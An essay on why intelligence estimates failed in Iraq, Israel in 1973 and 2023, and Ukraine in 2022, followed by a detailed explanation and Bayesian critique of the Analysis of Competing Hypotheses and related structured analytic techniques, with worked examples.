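After the 1991 war, intelligence agencies discovered that Iraq had deceived them and that its nuclear programme had been far larger than they had thought. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis calls the effect on analysts "overlearning". Having missed one hidden programme, they were determined not to miss another, and so were ready to see one that did not exist.

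Analysts treated Iraqi deception as a fact when it was a hypothesis. When United Nations inspectors searched for the mobile laboratories for years and found nothing, the CIA told a policymaker that this showed the laboratories were "well hidden". This breaks Bayes' rule. A search is certain to find nothing if there are no laboratories, and might find nothing if there are some, so a failed search can lower the probability that they exist or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the laboratories exist and thinks Iraq could hide them from four searches in five. A failed search should lower her confidence to 76%. The change is small, so she could reasonably keep her view after one or two failed searches, but not count them in its favour.

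Jervis adds that analysts paid little attention to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who defected in 1995 and said that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. The inquiries hardly mentioned this either.

### Israel in 1973 and 2023

The analysts' belief about Iraq led them to see a threat that didn't exist, whereas Israeli analysts in 1973 believed that no attack was coming. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and the Agranat Commission, appointed by Israel's government, investigated why the army was surprised. Military intelligence had held to the belief, which Israelis called "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

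When Egypt massed troops at the Suez Canal in 1973, Israeli military intelligence accepted that they were on an exercise. It attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of an Israeli attack. A junior officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for a war, but his superior did not pass the paper on. Soviet advisers' families began to leave both countries two days before the attack, but the intelligence chiefs still thought war unlikely. They changed their minds only when a trusted Egyptian agent warned them a few hours before the attack. They had reason to be sceptical, because Israel had reacted to an alarm that May and no attack had come.

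On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israeli army's own investigations, published in February 2025, found that it had assumed Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that any raid would cross the border at only a few points. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack more than a year before, but thought Hamas could not carry it out. According to the *New York Times*, an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel called the scenario imaginary. On the night before the attack Israeli officers noticed that phones in Gaza were switching to Israeli SIM cards. They had seen this before without an attack, and judged that it was probably another exercise.

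Each of these signs had an innocent explanation, and an officer could accept one without being careless, because Israel's neighbours hold many exercises and attack after few of them. The mistake was to explain each sign separately. Several signs that are each only twice as likely before an attack as at other times can together make an attack probable, if they do not all come from the same cause.

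### Ukraine in 2022

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British services warned that it was planning a large invasion. The French and German services, which could see the same troops on the border, doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much and that Russia had other options.

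French intelligence correctly judged how much invading Ukraine would harm Russia, but wrongly assumed that Russia's president had reached the same estimate. The Americans made a similar mistake about Saddam Hussein in 2002, when they could not see why a ruler with nothing to hide would obstruct inspectors and risk his regime. In 2022 the Americans were right about the invasion, but they also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and it didn't. The disagreement between the services can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because their evidence overlapped but was not identical. The Americans and British seem to have known more about Russia's plans, and they did not share everything.

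### Could a careful analyst have been right about Iraq?

Jervis thinks that the agencies made errors they could have corrected, but he argues that better analysis would have made the estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes less certain, not reversed it. Saddam had used poison gas, hidden weapons programmes and obstructed inspectors. No intelligence service, even in countries that opposed the war, concluded that he had given the programmes up. According to Jervis, no outside critic described Saddam's motives in a way close to what is now believed. Saddam's own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that he had no weapons of mass destruction. Jervis says the evidence was strong enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit but not to convict him in a criminal trial, and that the agencies wrote as if it met both standards.

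The WMD Commission emphasizes untested assumptions. It accepts that the analysts' initial belief was reasonable but says the belief "hardened into a presumption", so they demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region told the commission that publishing the idea would have been very hard, even as a red-team exercise.

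The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the commission concedes that considering this possibility would probably not have led analysts to the right answer, only warned policymakers that another answer existed. The disagreement depends on which question one asks. The purpose of the tubes was a technical question, and the facts that settled it were available. Specialists at the Energy Department and the International Atomic Energy Agency got it right, and in 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee agreed that the information had pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Whether Iraq had any banned weapons was a much harder question. The Energy Department reasoned well about the tubes but still got the larger nuclear question wrong. This supports Jervis, although the department's evidence on the nuclear question was weak, and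 the State Department's analysts, who had the same reports, said only that the case was not compelling.

Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, goes further than Jervis and argues that the failure to find weapons in Iraq does not show that the estimate of their probability was wrong. This is true of any single forecast, since events with a 10% probability sometimes happen. But the agencies had stated "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, a judgment that rested almost entirely on a man whom no American had been allowed to question. Analysts can be faulted for claiming high confidence on that basis, whatever investigators later found.

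### Hindsight, selection and mixed causes

The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that people who know how a case ended tend to overrate how well they would have handled it. Jervis accuses the Senate committee of treating inferences as reasonable only if they turned out to be correct, and thinks it would not have written the same report if troops had found the weapons in Iraq. The remark about well-hidden laboratories would have been just as illogical, but it might have seemed shrewd. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, everyone could see the importance of Arab students at flying schools. If the terrorists had used chemical trucks instead, Jervis is sure that investigators would have found neglected warnings about truck-driving schools.

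Jervis had faced this criticism himself. He co-wrote the CIA's review of its failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, and a reviewer complained in 1979 that he and his co-author never said what the "more probing" analysis they recommended would have concluded. Another CIA official pointed out that estimates in the 1950s and 1960s had repeatedly predicted the Shah's fall, but he had survived each time. An analyst in 1978 had reason to wait for strong evidence before predicting his fall again.

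Inquiries also have trouble separating faulty reasoning from other causes of failure. After 1998 the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own on Iraq's weapons programmes, which left analysts short of evidence. Collection could also mislead them. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and analysts who did not know this mistook some of the extra activity in the images for an increase in activity on the ground.

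The effect of political pressure is harder to assess. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had changed the estimates, and every analyst denied it. But an Energy Department analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the nuclear judgment. Jervis looks for better evidence in comparisons, noting that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, and that American agencies resisted strong pressure to say Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. He concludes that politics can't explain the original error, but suspects it explains why the agencies did not reconsider after inspectors returned to Iraq in autumn 2002 and found nothing.

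Selection is a more basic problem, because governments investigate failures far more often than successes. If untested assumptions turn up in eight out of ten failures, we still cannot judge their effect without knowing how often they turn up in successes. If they turn up equally often in both, they have no diagnostic value. Jervis suspects that successful estimates involve as much agreement and mutual reinforcement as failed ones. The WMD Commission's full *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) does include a chapter on Libya, with a section on "The Underpinnings of Success", but one case is too few to estimate how often untested assumptions occur in successes.

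## The structured methods as the handbooks teach them

The WMD Commission blamed the Iraq estimate partly on assumptions that analysts had never tested and a rival explanation they had never written up. Agencies teach structured techniques to prevent these errors, and their handbooks describe each technique step by step. A handbook is good evidence of what an agency believes and wants its analysts to do, but weaker evidence of what they do in practice. It is not evidence that a technique works unless it cites a test.

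The best-known writers on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) cite no evidence that it works. Heuer set out the method in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, and called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In a footnote to the passage, he says only that he developed it for analysts with difficult problems. The US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* calls ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to absorb, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the primer offers no evidence for this.

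Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University, argues in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish foundation, that the main value of structured techniques is that other people can see and check the reasoning. He allows that the techniques may improve accuracy only modestly. He also suggests that they may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine and French and German analysts did not, though the Americans and British also seem to have had better information.

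### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

In Heuer's worked example, the analyst must judge whether Iraq will retaliate after American missiles hit the headquarters of its intelligence service in June 1993. Heuer invented the evidence, so the example illustrates the procedure but cannot show whether it leads to right answers.

In step 1, analysts with different backgrounds list every possible answer before they judge any. Heuer's list has three: Iraq will not retaliate, it will sponsor some minor terrorist actions, or it is planning a major terrorist attack. This step guards against satisficing, since an analyst who never thinks of the right answer cannot choose it. The group then cuts the list to a manageable length, for Heuer no more than about seven. It can drop a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts, but should keep one that merely lacks evidence so far, because nobody will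 look for evidence for a hypothesis that is no longer listed.

Deception is Heuer's main example of a hypothesis to keep, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, shortly after American agencies had concluded that there was no sign of a near-term test. India had prepared for a test in 1995–96 without much concealment, and the United States noticed and pressed it to stop. Heuer (2007) argues in *The Future of “Alternative Analysis”* that analysts using ACH would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations, and would have found it very hard to refute. But he already knew what India had done, so hindsight may have made the missing hypothesis look more obvious than it was.

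In step 2 the analyst lists the evidence and arguments, including her own assumptions. Two of the six items in the Iraq example are assumptions: that Iraq does not want another war with the United States, and that Saddam would lose too much face by doing nothing. Heuer wanted assumptions on the list because they often drive the final judgment. The analyst also asks what she should expect to see if each hypothesis were true, and notes what is missing, so that she does not consider only what sources report. For example, if an army on the border has not brought up ammunition, that may matter more than anything it has done.

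In step 3 she puts the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then rates one row at a time. Heuer used plus and minus signs. Mandel and colleagues describe a version with a five-point scale, on which −2 means highly inconsistent, −1 inconsistent, 0 neutral or not applicable, +1 consistent and +2 highly consistent. Heuer's ratings, converted to that scale, look like this:

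| Evidence or assumption | Iraq will not retaliate | Minor terrorist actions | Major terrorist attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saddam says publicly that he will not retaliate | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Iraq launched no terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Assumption: Iraq does not want to provoke another war | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Iraq's radio broadcasts to its agents become longer or more frequent | −1 | +1 | +1 |
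| Iraq tells its embassies to take more security precautions | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Assumption: Saddam would lose too much face by not retaliating | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Inconsistency score | −4 | 0 | −2 |

Working along the rows guards against confirmation bias, because an analyst rating each item against all three hypotheses will see whether the evidence for her favourite also fits the others. Heuer rated Saddam's statement consistent with all three, because Saddam might promise restraint and then attack. The broadcasts are diagnostic, because Iraq would be more likely to increase them if it were planning to retaliate.

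The handbooks are vague about what "consistent" means. Heuer suggests, as an optional refinement, asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Mandel and colleagues note that the British defence ministry's 2013 handbook tells analysts to ask that question for every hypothesis, whereas the American primer leaves them to decide whether an item "could support" one hypothesis or several. Two analysts who agree about the facts could therefore fill in the same cell differently.

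In step 4, the analyst edits the matrix. She deletes items that do not help to separate the hypotheses, here Saddam's statement, and saves them in a separate list. This keeps her from mistaking a large amount of evidence for strong evidence. She can also reword a hypothesis, add one, or merge two that no evidence distinguishes. Deleting an item that has the same rating in every column cannot change the ranking, because it changes every score by the same amount. But an item can become diagnostic later. If she added the hypothesis that Iraq would threaten revenge loudly and then do nothing, Saddam's promise of restraint would count against it, and she would have to put the statement back.

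In step 5 she adds up only the negative ratings in each column. Minor terrorist actions have none, so they come out as the most likely outcome, and no retaliation comes out as the least likely. Heuer ignored the positive ratings because anyone can make a long list of facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis. Hard evidence that contradicts a reasonable hypothesis is more difficult to find, and he thought it much more significant. He borrowed the idea from the scientific practice of trying to refute hypotheses, and meant it as a remedy for confirmation bias. Mandel and colleagues object that the rule throws away useful evidence.

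Heuer calls the ranking rough and leaves the decision to the analyst. If she disagrees with the matrix, he says, she must have left out something that influenced her, and she should go back and add it. This lets a reviewer question reasons that would otherwise stay hidden. But it also lets her add rows until the matrix supports what she believed at the start, which is the bias the method is supposed to reduce.

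In step 6, the sensitivity check, she asks how the answer would change if a few critical items were wrong. This guards against conclusions that depend on one unexamined assumption. In the Iraq matrix, the obvious item to test is the assumption about Saddam's pride. Without it, the score for no retaliation improves from −4 to −2, level with a major attack. Iraq might also have warned its embassies because it feared another American strike, which would be consistent with no retaliation and would improve the score to −1. If the radio broadcasts were also just a routine change of schedule, the score would reach 0, level with minor terrorist actions. The case that Iraq will retaliate at all therefore depends on three items, including a guess about Saddam's feelings.

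Heuer tells analysts to go back to the original reports on such items rather than rely on someone else's summary. If an adversary may be deceiving them, they should ask whether the adversary knows about the source and could have fed it false information. Iraq could have lengthened its broadcasts because it knew the Americans were listening.

In step 7 the analyst reports how likely each hypothesis is, so that the reader doesn't hear one answer and forget that it could be wrong. Heuer says that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance, leaving a 15% to 45% chance that a decision based on it will go wrong. The matrix doesn't give her these percentages. Scores of 0, −2 and −4 put the hypotheses in order, but she has to judge how far apart they are. Heuer admits that analysts have reasons to avoid this step, because alternatives make a report longer and less persuasive,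 and a reader may seize on one that the analyst rejected.

In step 8 she names in advance the events that would change her mind. For Iraq these might be the arrest of an Iraqi agent watching an American embassy, or a return to the normal broadcasting schedule. Writing them down will make it harder for her to explain them away when they happen, as the CIA explained away the inspectors' failure to find Iraq's mobile laboratories.

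Heuer did not expect analysts to go through all eight steps every time. Once they have practised the method, he writes, they can build its main ideas into their ordinary thinking and save the full procedure for highly controversial issues. He says no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, though he believes this one improves the odds.

Later versions of ACH give more attention to disagreement among analysts. *Argumentation in the Intelligence Domain* (Visser, Zografistou and colleagues, 2024) lists nine steps from the 2020 edition of a handbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, a former CIA officer. The added step is to review where analysts' assessments diverge. Heuer had reported in 2007 that many CIA users valued ACH most for helping them understand their differences with colleagues, since they could trace a disagreement to particular ratings. They also said that arguing about a matrix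 was less personal. He gave no figures, and he was promoting software based on his own method.

### Four shorter techniques

A key assumptions check is meant to catch beliefs so familiar that nobody examines them any more. An analyst writes down her judgment and every premise behind it, including those she would not normally state. For each premise, she asks why it must be true and what could make it false. An Israeli officer using the check in 1973 would have had to write that Egypt would not fight without aircraft able to strike Israel's airfields, and then explain how he would know if Egypt had changed its mind.

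In devil's advocacy, a manager chooses someone to build the strongest possible case against an agreed view, whether or not that person believes the case. The advocate looks for weak assumptions, doubtful sources and evidence that the majority set aside. Agencies use the technique to keep analysts from accepting an answer just because their colleagues have. Its weakness is that colleagues can easily dismiss an objection when they know a manager ordered it.

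Klein, the psychologist behind the theory of frames, devised the premortem for project teams. Before a report goes out, the team imagines that several months have passed and that its judgment has proved badly wrong. Each member writes down an explanation, and the group goes through them all. The Ostrel analyst's team might write that the informant invented the orders, or that the president was bluffing and Varda gave in. The premortem guards against overconfidence. It also helps junior people voice a doubt, because everyone has to supply one.

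A list of indicators is a longer version of step 8 of ACH. For each hypothesis, the analyst lists events she would expect to see before it came true, and checks the lists regularly. The best indicators are highly diagnostic. A ban on Ostrel's soldiers telephoning home would be a better sign of an attack than the blood trucks, because a bluffing army wants the world to hear about its preparations. Gustafson argues that choosing indicators in advance helps analysts notice weak signals and counters hindsight bias.

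### Grading sources and information

None of these techniques can correct for a false report that everyone believes. Agencies therefore keep track of where each item came from and how far they trust it. NATO countries grade a report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the information, a scheme often known as the Admiralty code:

| Grade | What the letter means for the source | What the number means for the information |
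| --- | --- | --- |
| A or 1 | Completely reliable | Other sources confirm it |
| B or 2 | Usually reliable | Probably true |
| C or 3 | Fairly reliable | Possibly true |
| D or 4 | Often unreliable | Doubtful |
| E or 5 | Unreliable | Improbable |
| F or 6 | No basis for a judgment | No basis for a judgment |

The letter depends on the source's record and access, and the number on how well the report fits with other information. An honest diplomat with an excellent record may pass on a false rumour, which an analyst might grade B5. A habitual liar may say something that satellite images confirm, which would be E1. With only one grade, the analyst would have to mark the diplomat down for a rumour he did not start, or trust the rumour because she trusts him. The distinction matters most when an adversary may be planting information. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) list both source reliability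 and information credibility among the issues a formal method must address to resist deception.

The Ostrel analyst might grade her informant C3, since some of his earlier reports were right and others wrong, and nobody has confirmed this one. An F means that she has no basis for judging the source, not that the source is worse than an E. She would give an F to the officer on the telephone, whom she has never heard before.

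Circular reporting can give a false report a grade of 1, so analysts need to know who a source is, or at least that two sources are different people. Analysts may also give the same source different letters, because one analyst's "usually reliable" may be another's "fairly reliable". The grades do not measure diagnosticity. The Ostrel government's announcement is not diagnostic, even if the analyst is sure that the government made it.

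In the ACH software that Heuer described in 2007, the analyst enters the type of source, its credibility and its relevance next to each item before she rates it against the hypotheses. Without these entries, a fabricator's story and a clear photograph count equally in the matrix. But she has to decide for herself how much a grade of C3 should reduce a rating.

Readers of a finished report need some of this information too. In addition to the American standards on describing sources, Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the sources behind their judgments in endnotes. A reader who sees only "multiple sensitive sources", as in the Iraq estimate, cannot tell whether the judgment depends on four people or one. An endnote for each claim would let her tell, as long as the agencies that collected the reports know who their sources are.

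### Argument maps and Wigmore charts

An endnote links a claim to a source but does not show how the analyst got from one to the other, and neither does a matrix. Visser and colleagues give the example of a witness who reports a trail of smoke moving east. The hypotheses are that damaged enemy tanks are moving east, that the wind is driving a forest fire, or that a herd of animals is migrating. A plus sign under "tanks" stands for a chain of steps: the witness saw smoke, not dust, the smoke came from vehicles, the vehicles were tanks, and the tanks were the enemy's. The analyst may have a good reason for three of these steps and none for the fourth, and the plus sign would not show this.

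In an argument map, each step has its own box. The conclusion is at the top, with reasons and objections below it, and each of those can have reasons and objections of its own. *Argument Mapping and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (AM vs ACH)* (2009), a blog summary of an article comparing the two methods, uses Saddam's statement from Heuer's example. If an analyst needs evidence that Saddam really made the statement, she may have to build a second matrix, but on a map she adds another level. The matrix is better when there are several hypotheses, because she adds a column for each, while a map soon fills with crossing lines or repeats the same evidence in several places.

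Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who develops argument mapping, has tried to get around this with what he calls hypothesis mapping, an extension of argument maps for choosing the best of several explanations. He offered it as an alternative to ACH in *Exploring New Directions for Intelligence Analysis* (2012). Lengbeyer (2014), in *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community*, maps the argument about Iraq's nuclear activities around 2002 and concludes that mapping helps people build and criticise arguments more thoroughly. Investigators had already exposed the faults in that argument, which makes them easier to find on a map. He also says that the value of mapping will depend on how it compares with rival methods, and a single example cannot settle that.

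Lawyers had a similar tool long before intelligence agencies did. In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial. The lawyer writes a numbered list of every fact, statement and inference, then draws each as a symbol, with squares for testimony and circles for circumstantial evidence. Lines connect the symbols up to the point the lawyer has to prove. A witness's claim to have seen the defendant at the window is one item, and the inference that the defendant was there is another. Because the two are separate, the lawyer can attack the step between them, for instance by showing that the street was dark. An intelligence analyst can separate "the informant says the brigades have orders" from "the brigades have orders" in the same way. Charting a real case takes a lot of work, because the chart can run to hundreds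 of items.

### What happens when a source is withdrawn

All these records together form an audit trail, which lets someone else follow a judgment back to the reports behind it. Reviewers need it most when a source turns out to be bad. On a map, the Ostrel analyst's reasoning on the evening before the minister's meeting might look like this:

- Conclusion: Ostrel will attack within the month.
  - Reason: the army expects casualties.
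    - Source: satellite image of a field hospital and blood trucks (A2).
  - Reason: the brigades have orders to attack.
    - Source: informant in the defence ministry (C3).
  - Objection: the troops expect to be home in ten days.
    - Source: intercepted call from an officer to his wife (F3).
    - Reply: the officer is lying to her, because the brigades have orders to attack.

After the blood trucks, her odds were 3 to 4, or 43%, and the informant's report raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. This is higher than her earlier 67% because she has since decided that the officer was lying and no longer counts his call.

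At midnight a colleague proves that the informant is a fabricator. When the analyst crosses out his report, the claim that the brigades have orders loses its only source. The reply to the objection depended on that claim, so it fails too, and the phone call counts against an attack again. Multiplying the odds of 3 to 4 by two-thirds for the call gives 1 to 2, or 33%. If she had kept only a list of evidence and deleted the informant's report from it, she would have stopped at 43%, because her estimate would still have left out the phone call on the basis of his report.

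Analysts also have to be able to trace forwards, from the source to every report that relied on him. A colleague who quoted her 75% in a paper on Varda's defences needs to be told about the fabrication, even if he has never heard of the informant. The Defense Intelligence Agency failed to do this in 2002 when it issued a notice about an Iraqi fabricator.

Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, argue that analysts should prepare for such a reversal while they still believe the report. In their version of ACH, the analyst also considers what would follow if an item of evidence were false. They warn that a model that covers only the case in which it is true stops being relevant when the evidence changes. This doubles some of the work, and most of the extra work will turn out to be unnecessary because most reports are never withdrawn.

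Software can do the recalculation. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) describes Cogent, a program in which analysts build a diagram of their evidence, its credibility, their assumptions and their intermediate conclusions. When someone revises an item, the program updates the rest of the analysis. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) describes another approach, in which analysts attach uncertainty to each item according to their confidence in its source. The paper argues that this kind of diagram should reduce confirmation bias as ACH does, because analysts concentrate on conflicts between evidence and hypotheses, but this is not a test result. In either system, a change can spread only along links that the analyst entered. If she never recorded that the informant's report was her reason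 for ignoring the phone call, the program will not bring the call back into the analysis when she revises the report.

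## Mathematical analysis of the ACH matrix

Anyone can check the ACH scoring rule on paper by comparing its answers with those of Bayes' rule for the same evidence. The comparison shows what errors a person would make by following ACH exactly. It can't show how many analysts do that, or whether they would reason better without a matrix.

### Two ways of adding up evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies and ACH adds, so the comparison needs logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, each unit stands for a doubling of the odds. If the items of evidence E1, E2 and so on are independent under each hypothesis, the odds of a hypothesis H against a rival R become a sum:

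log odds of H against R = log [P(H) / P(R)] + log [P(E1 given H) / P(E1 given R)] + log [P(E2 given H) / P(E2 given R)] + …

In the invented case, the Ostrel analyst's base rate of 1 to 4 counts as −2. The blood trucks add 1.58, the officer's phone call subtracts 0.58, and the informant's report adds 2. The total is 1, which means odds of 2 to 1, the same 67% she reached by multiplying.

When there are more than two hypotheses, it is easier to give each one its own score:

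Bayes score of H = log P(H) + log P(E1 given H) + log P(E2 given H) + …

The difference between two scores is the log odds of one hypothesis against the other. The inconsistency score in ACH is also a sum over the evidence:

inconsistency score of H = min(r1, 0) + min(r2, 0) + …

Here r1 is the rating of the first item, from −2 to +2, and min(r1, 0) is r1 if r1 is negative and zero otherwise. ACH therefore has no term for the base rate, uses a whole-number rating where Bayes' rule uses the logarithm of a likelihood, and counts every positive rating as zero.

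Counting positive ratings as zero has some basis in probability. A probability cannot be greater than 1, so its logarithm cannot be greater than zero. Every item of evidence therefore lowers a hypothesis's Bayes score unless the hypothesis makes that item certain. ACH will rank hypotheses as Bayes' rule does if the base rates are equal, the negative ratings are proportional to the logarithms of the likelihoods, and any evidence not rated negative for a hypothesis is practically certain under it. But most evidence that fits a hypothesis is far from certain under it. The Ostrel analyst could reasonably mark blood trucks as consistent with both an attack and an exercise, and the scores would then not reflect that the trucks are three times as likely before an attack.

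Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favours B because its inconsistency score is −1, compared with −2 for A, although four of the five items fit A very well and only one fits B. Suppose the ratings from −2 to +2 stand for likelihoods of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Multiplying the likelihoods for each hypothesis makes A two and a half times as probable as B, if the base rates are equal. But if −2 stands for a likelihood of 1%, B is four times as probable as A. ACH gives the right answer when the evidence against a hypothesis comes close to ruling it out, and often the wrong one when it doesn't.

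### Can one fact refute a hypothesis?

Heuer had such near-fatal evidence in mind when he wrote, in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this idea comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. Intelligence questions usually concern a particular case, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report can seldom settle them either way.

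Under Bayes' rule, evidence refutes a hypothesis only if the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis is zero, and reports from doubtful sources almost never have a likelihood of zero. Suppose the Ostrel analyst receives a report that the president has ordered the brigades home. If the report is true, there will be no attack. But Ostrel might plant such a report before an attack, and she thinks she would receive one before 5% of attacks and in 40% of other build-ups. The report should lower her estimate of the probability of an attack from 67% to 20%.

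When an analyst's list of hypotheses is complete and only one can be true, evidence against one hypothesis is also evidence for the others taken together. Evidence that lowers the probability of an attack, for example, raises the combined probability of the alternatives by the same amount. Heuer's advice to look for evidence against a favourite hypothesis may still be good, since people tend not to look for it, but it does not justify ignoring the other evidence they find. Heuer himself conceded that the scientific method "cannot be applied in toto to intuitive judgment".

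### The four tribes

Mandel and colleagues wrote a problem whose answer can be calculated. A government has captured a randomly chosen man in Zuma, an invented region with four tribes, and has questioned him under a truth serum, so the analyst can assume he did not lie. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analyst gets twelve clues about the man and the percentage of each tribe that has each characteristic. The table restates those percentages as likelihoods. For example, 90% of the Acanda practise a religion and the man does not, so the likelihood of that clue is 10% if he is an Acanda.

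| What the man is like | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses social media | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Speaks Zebin | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Has a job | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Does not practise a religion | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Does not come from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Was not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
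| Does not have high social status | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Has no political affiliation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Does not have fair skin | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

If the clues are independent within each tribe, multiplying down a tribe's column gives the share of its members who would match the man on all twelve. The shares are 9.3 per million for the Acanda, 4.1 for the Bango, 8.5 for the Conda and 3.8 for the Dengo. On the evidence alone, he is slightly more likely to be an Acanda than a Conda.

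But there are six Conda for every Acanda. If 100 million people lived in Zuma, about 46 Acanda would match him, along with 82 Bango, 256 Conda and 171 Dengo. Of these 556 people, 46% are Conda. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) gives the same solution. Few of the British analysts who tried the problem found it.

For the ACH matrix, suppose that an analyst rates a likelihood of 10% as −2 and one of 25% as −1, and finds everything higher neutral or consistent:

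| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability if the base rates were equal | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Probability with the real base rates | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Inconsistency score | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

All four tribes tie because every column contains exactly two likelihoods of 10% and three of 25%. They would tie whatever negative ratings the analyst gave those two figures. The tribes differ in their share of the population, which the matrix leaves out, and in their likelihoods of 40% and above, which ACH counts as zero.

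Other scoring rules give different rankings. If the analyst also rates 40% as −1, the Dengo fall to −9 and come last, although they are the second most probable tribe. She could instead compare the likelihoods along each row, giving −2 to any below a fifth of the highest and −1 to any other that is at most a third of it. The Conda and Dengo would then lead with −3, and the Acanda and Bango would have −5. The Conda and Dengo are the two most probable tribes, but this rule puts them first only by luck, because the scores ignore the population shares, and without those shares the Acanda should have come first.

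An analyst could correct much of this with one more row. The base rate is one more term in the Bayes score, so she can treat each tribe's share of the population as another clue. Under the original rule, the 5% share of the Acanda earns −2 and the 20% share of the Bango earns −1. The totals become −9 for the Acanda, −8 for the Bango, and −7 for the Conda and the Dengo. Apart from the tie at the top, this is the correct order. Heuer would have allowed the extra row, since he wanted assumptions and general arguments in the matrix. But Mandel and colleagues point out that ACH does nothing to ensure that analysts consider base rates, and Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to depart from Bayes' rule when the base rates are very unequal.

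The "correct" answer of 46% also depends on the assumption that the clues are independent. Both papers call this assumption reasonable because they found no sign that analysts thought about links between clues. However, the man speaks both of Zuma's languages, Zebin and Zimban. Among the Bango, 75% speak Zebin and 25% speak Zimban. If every Bango speaks exactly one language, the man cannot be a Bango, and the probability that he is a Conda rises to about 54%. The Conda are still the most likely group, but an analyst who noticed this and answered 54% would score as less accurate than one who did not notice.

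### What a plus sign means, and when two are one

Mandel and colleagues consider the lack of a definition of "consistent" perhaps a more basic problem than the arithmetic. An analyst might take the word to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, that one makes the other plausible or necessary, or just that the evidence resembles what she would expect.

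The difference can change the answer. Pope and Jøsang take an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elässer of the MITRE Corporation, in which an analyst learns that krypton gas has been detected in a Middle Eastern country. Enriching uranium releases krypton, so she may conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose that 10% of such countries are enriching uranium, and that a detection is 90% likely if they are and 60% likely if they are not. The detection then raises the probability of enrichment only from 10% to 14%. Asking how probable krypton would be under each hypothesis makes the analyst consider the pipelines, which she can easily forget if she asks how probable enrichment is, given krypton.

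The matrix also counts related evidence more than once. In Heuer's Iraq matrix, the radio broadcasts and the warnings to embassies each score −1 against the hypothesis of no retaliation. If Iraq did both because it expected another American strike, they should not count as two independent signs of retaliation. Simple uses of Bayes' rule have the same problem. In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005) consider the problem particularly serious for rumours and deception, where many reports may come from one source.

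### Likelihoods that nobody knows

Heuer can answer some of these objections because he left the decision to the analyst rather than the matrix. Showing that the totals are wrong therefore doesn't show that the analyst would be wrong. But this leaves the analyst with little guidance. If four hypotheses tie at −7, she has to choose by intuition, which the method was supposed to discipline.

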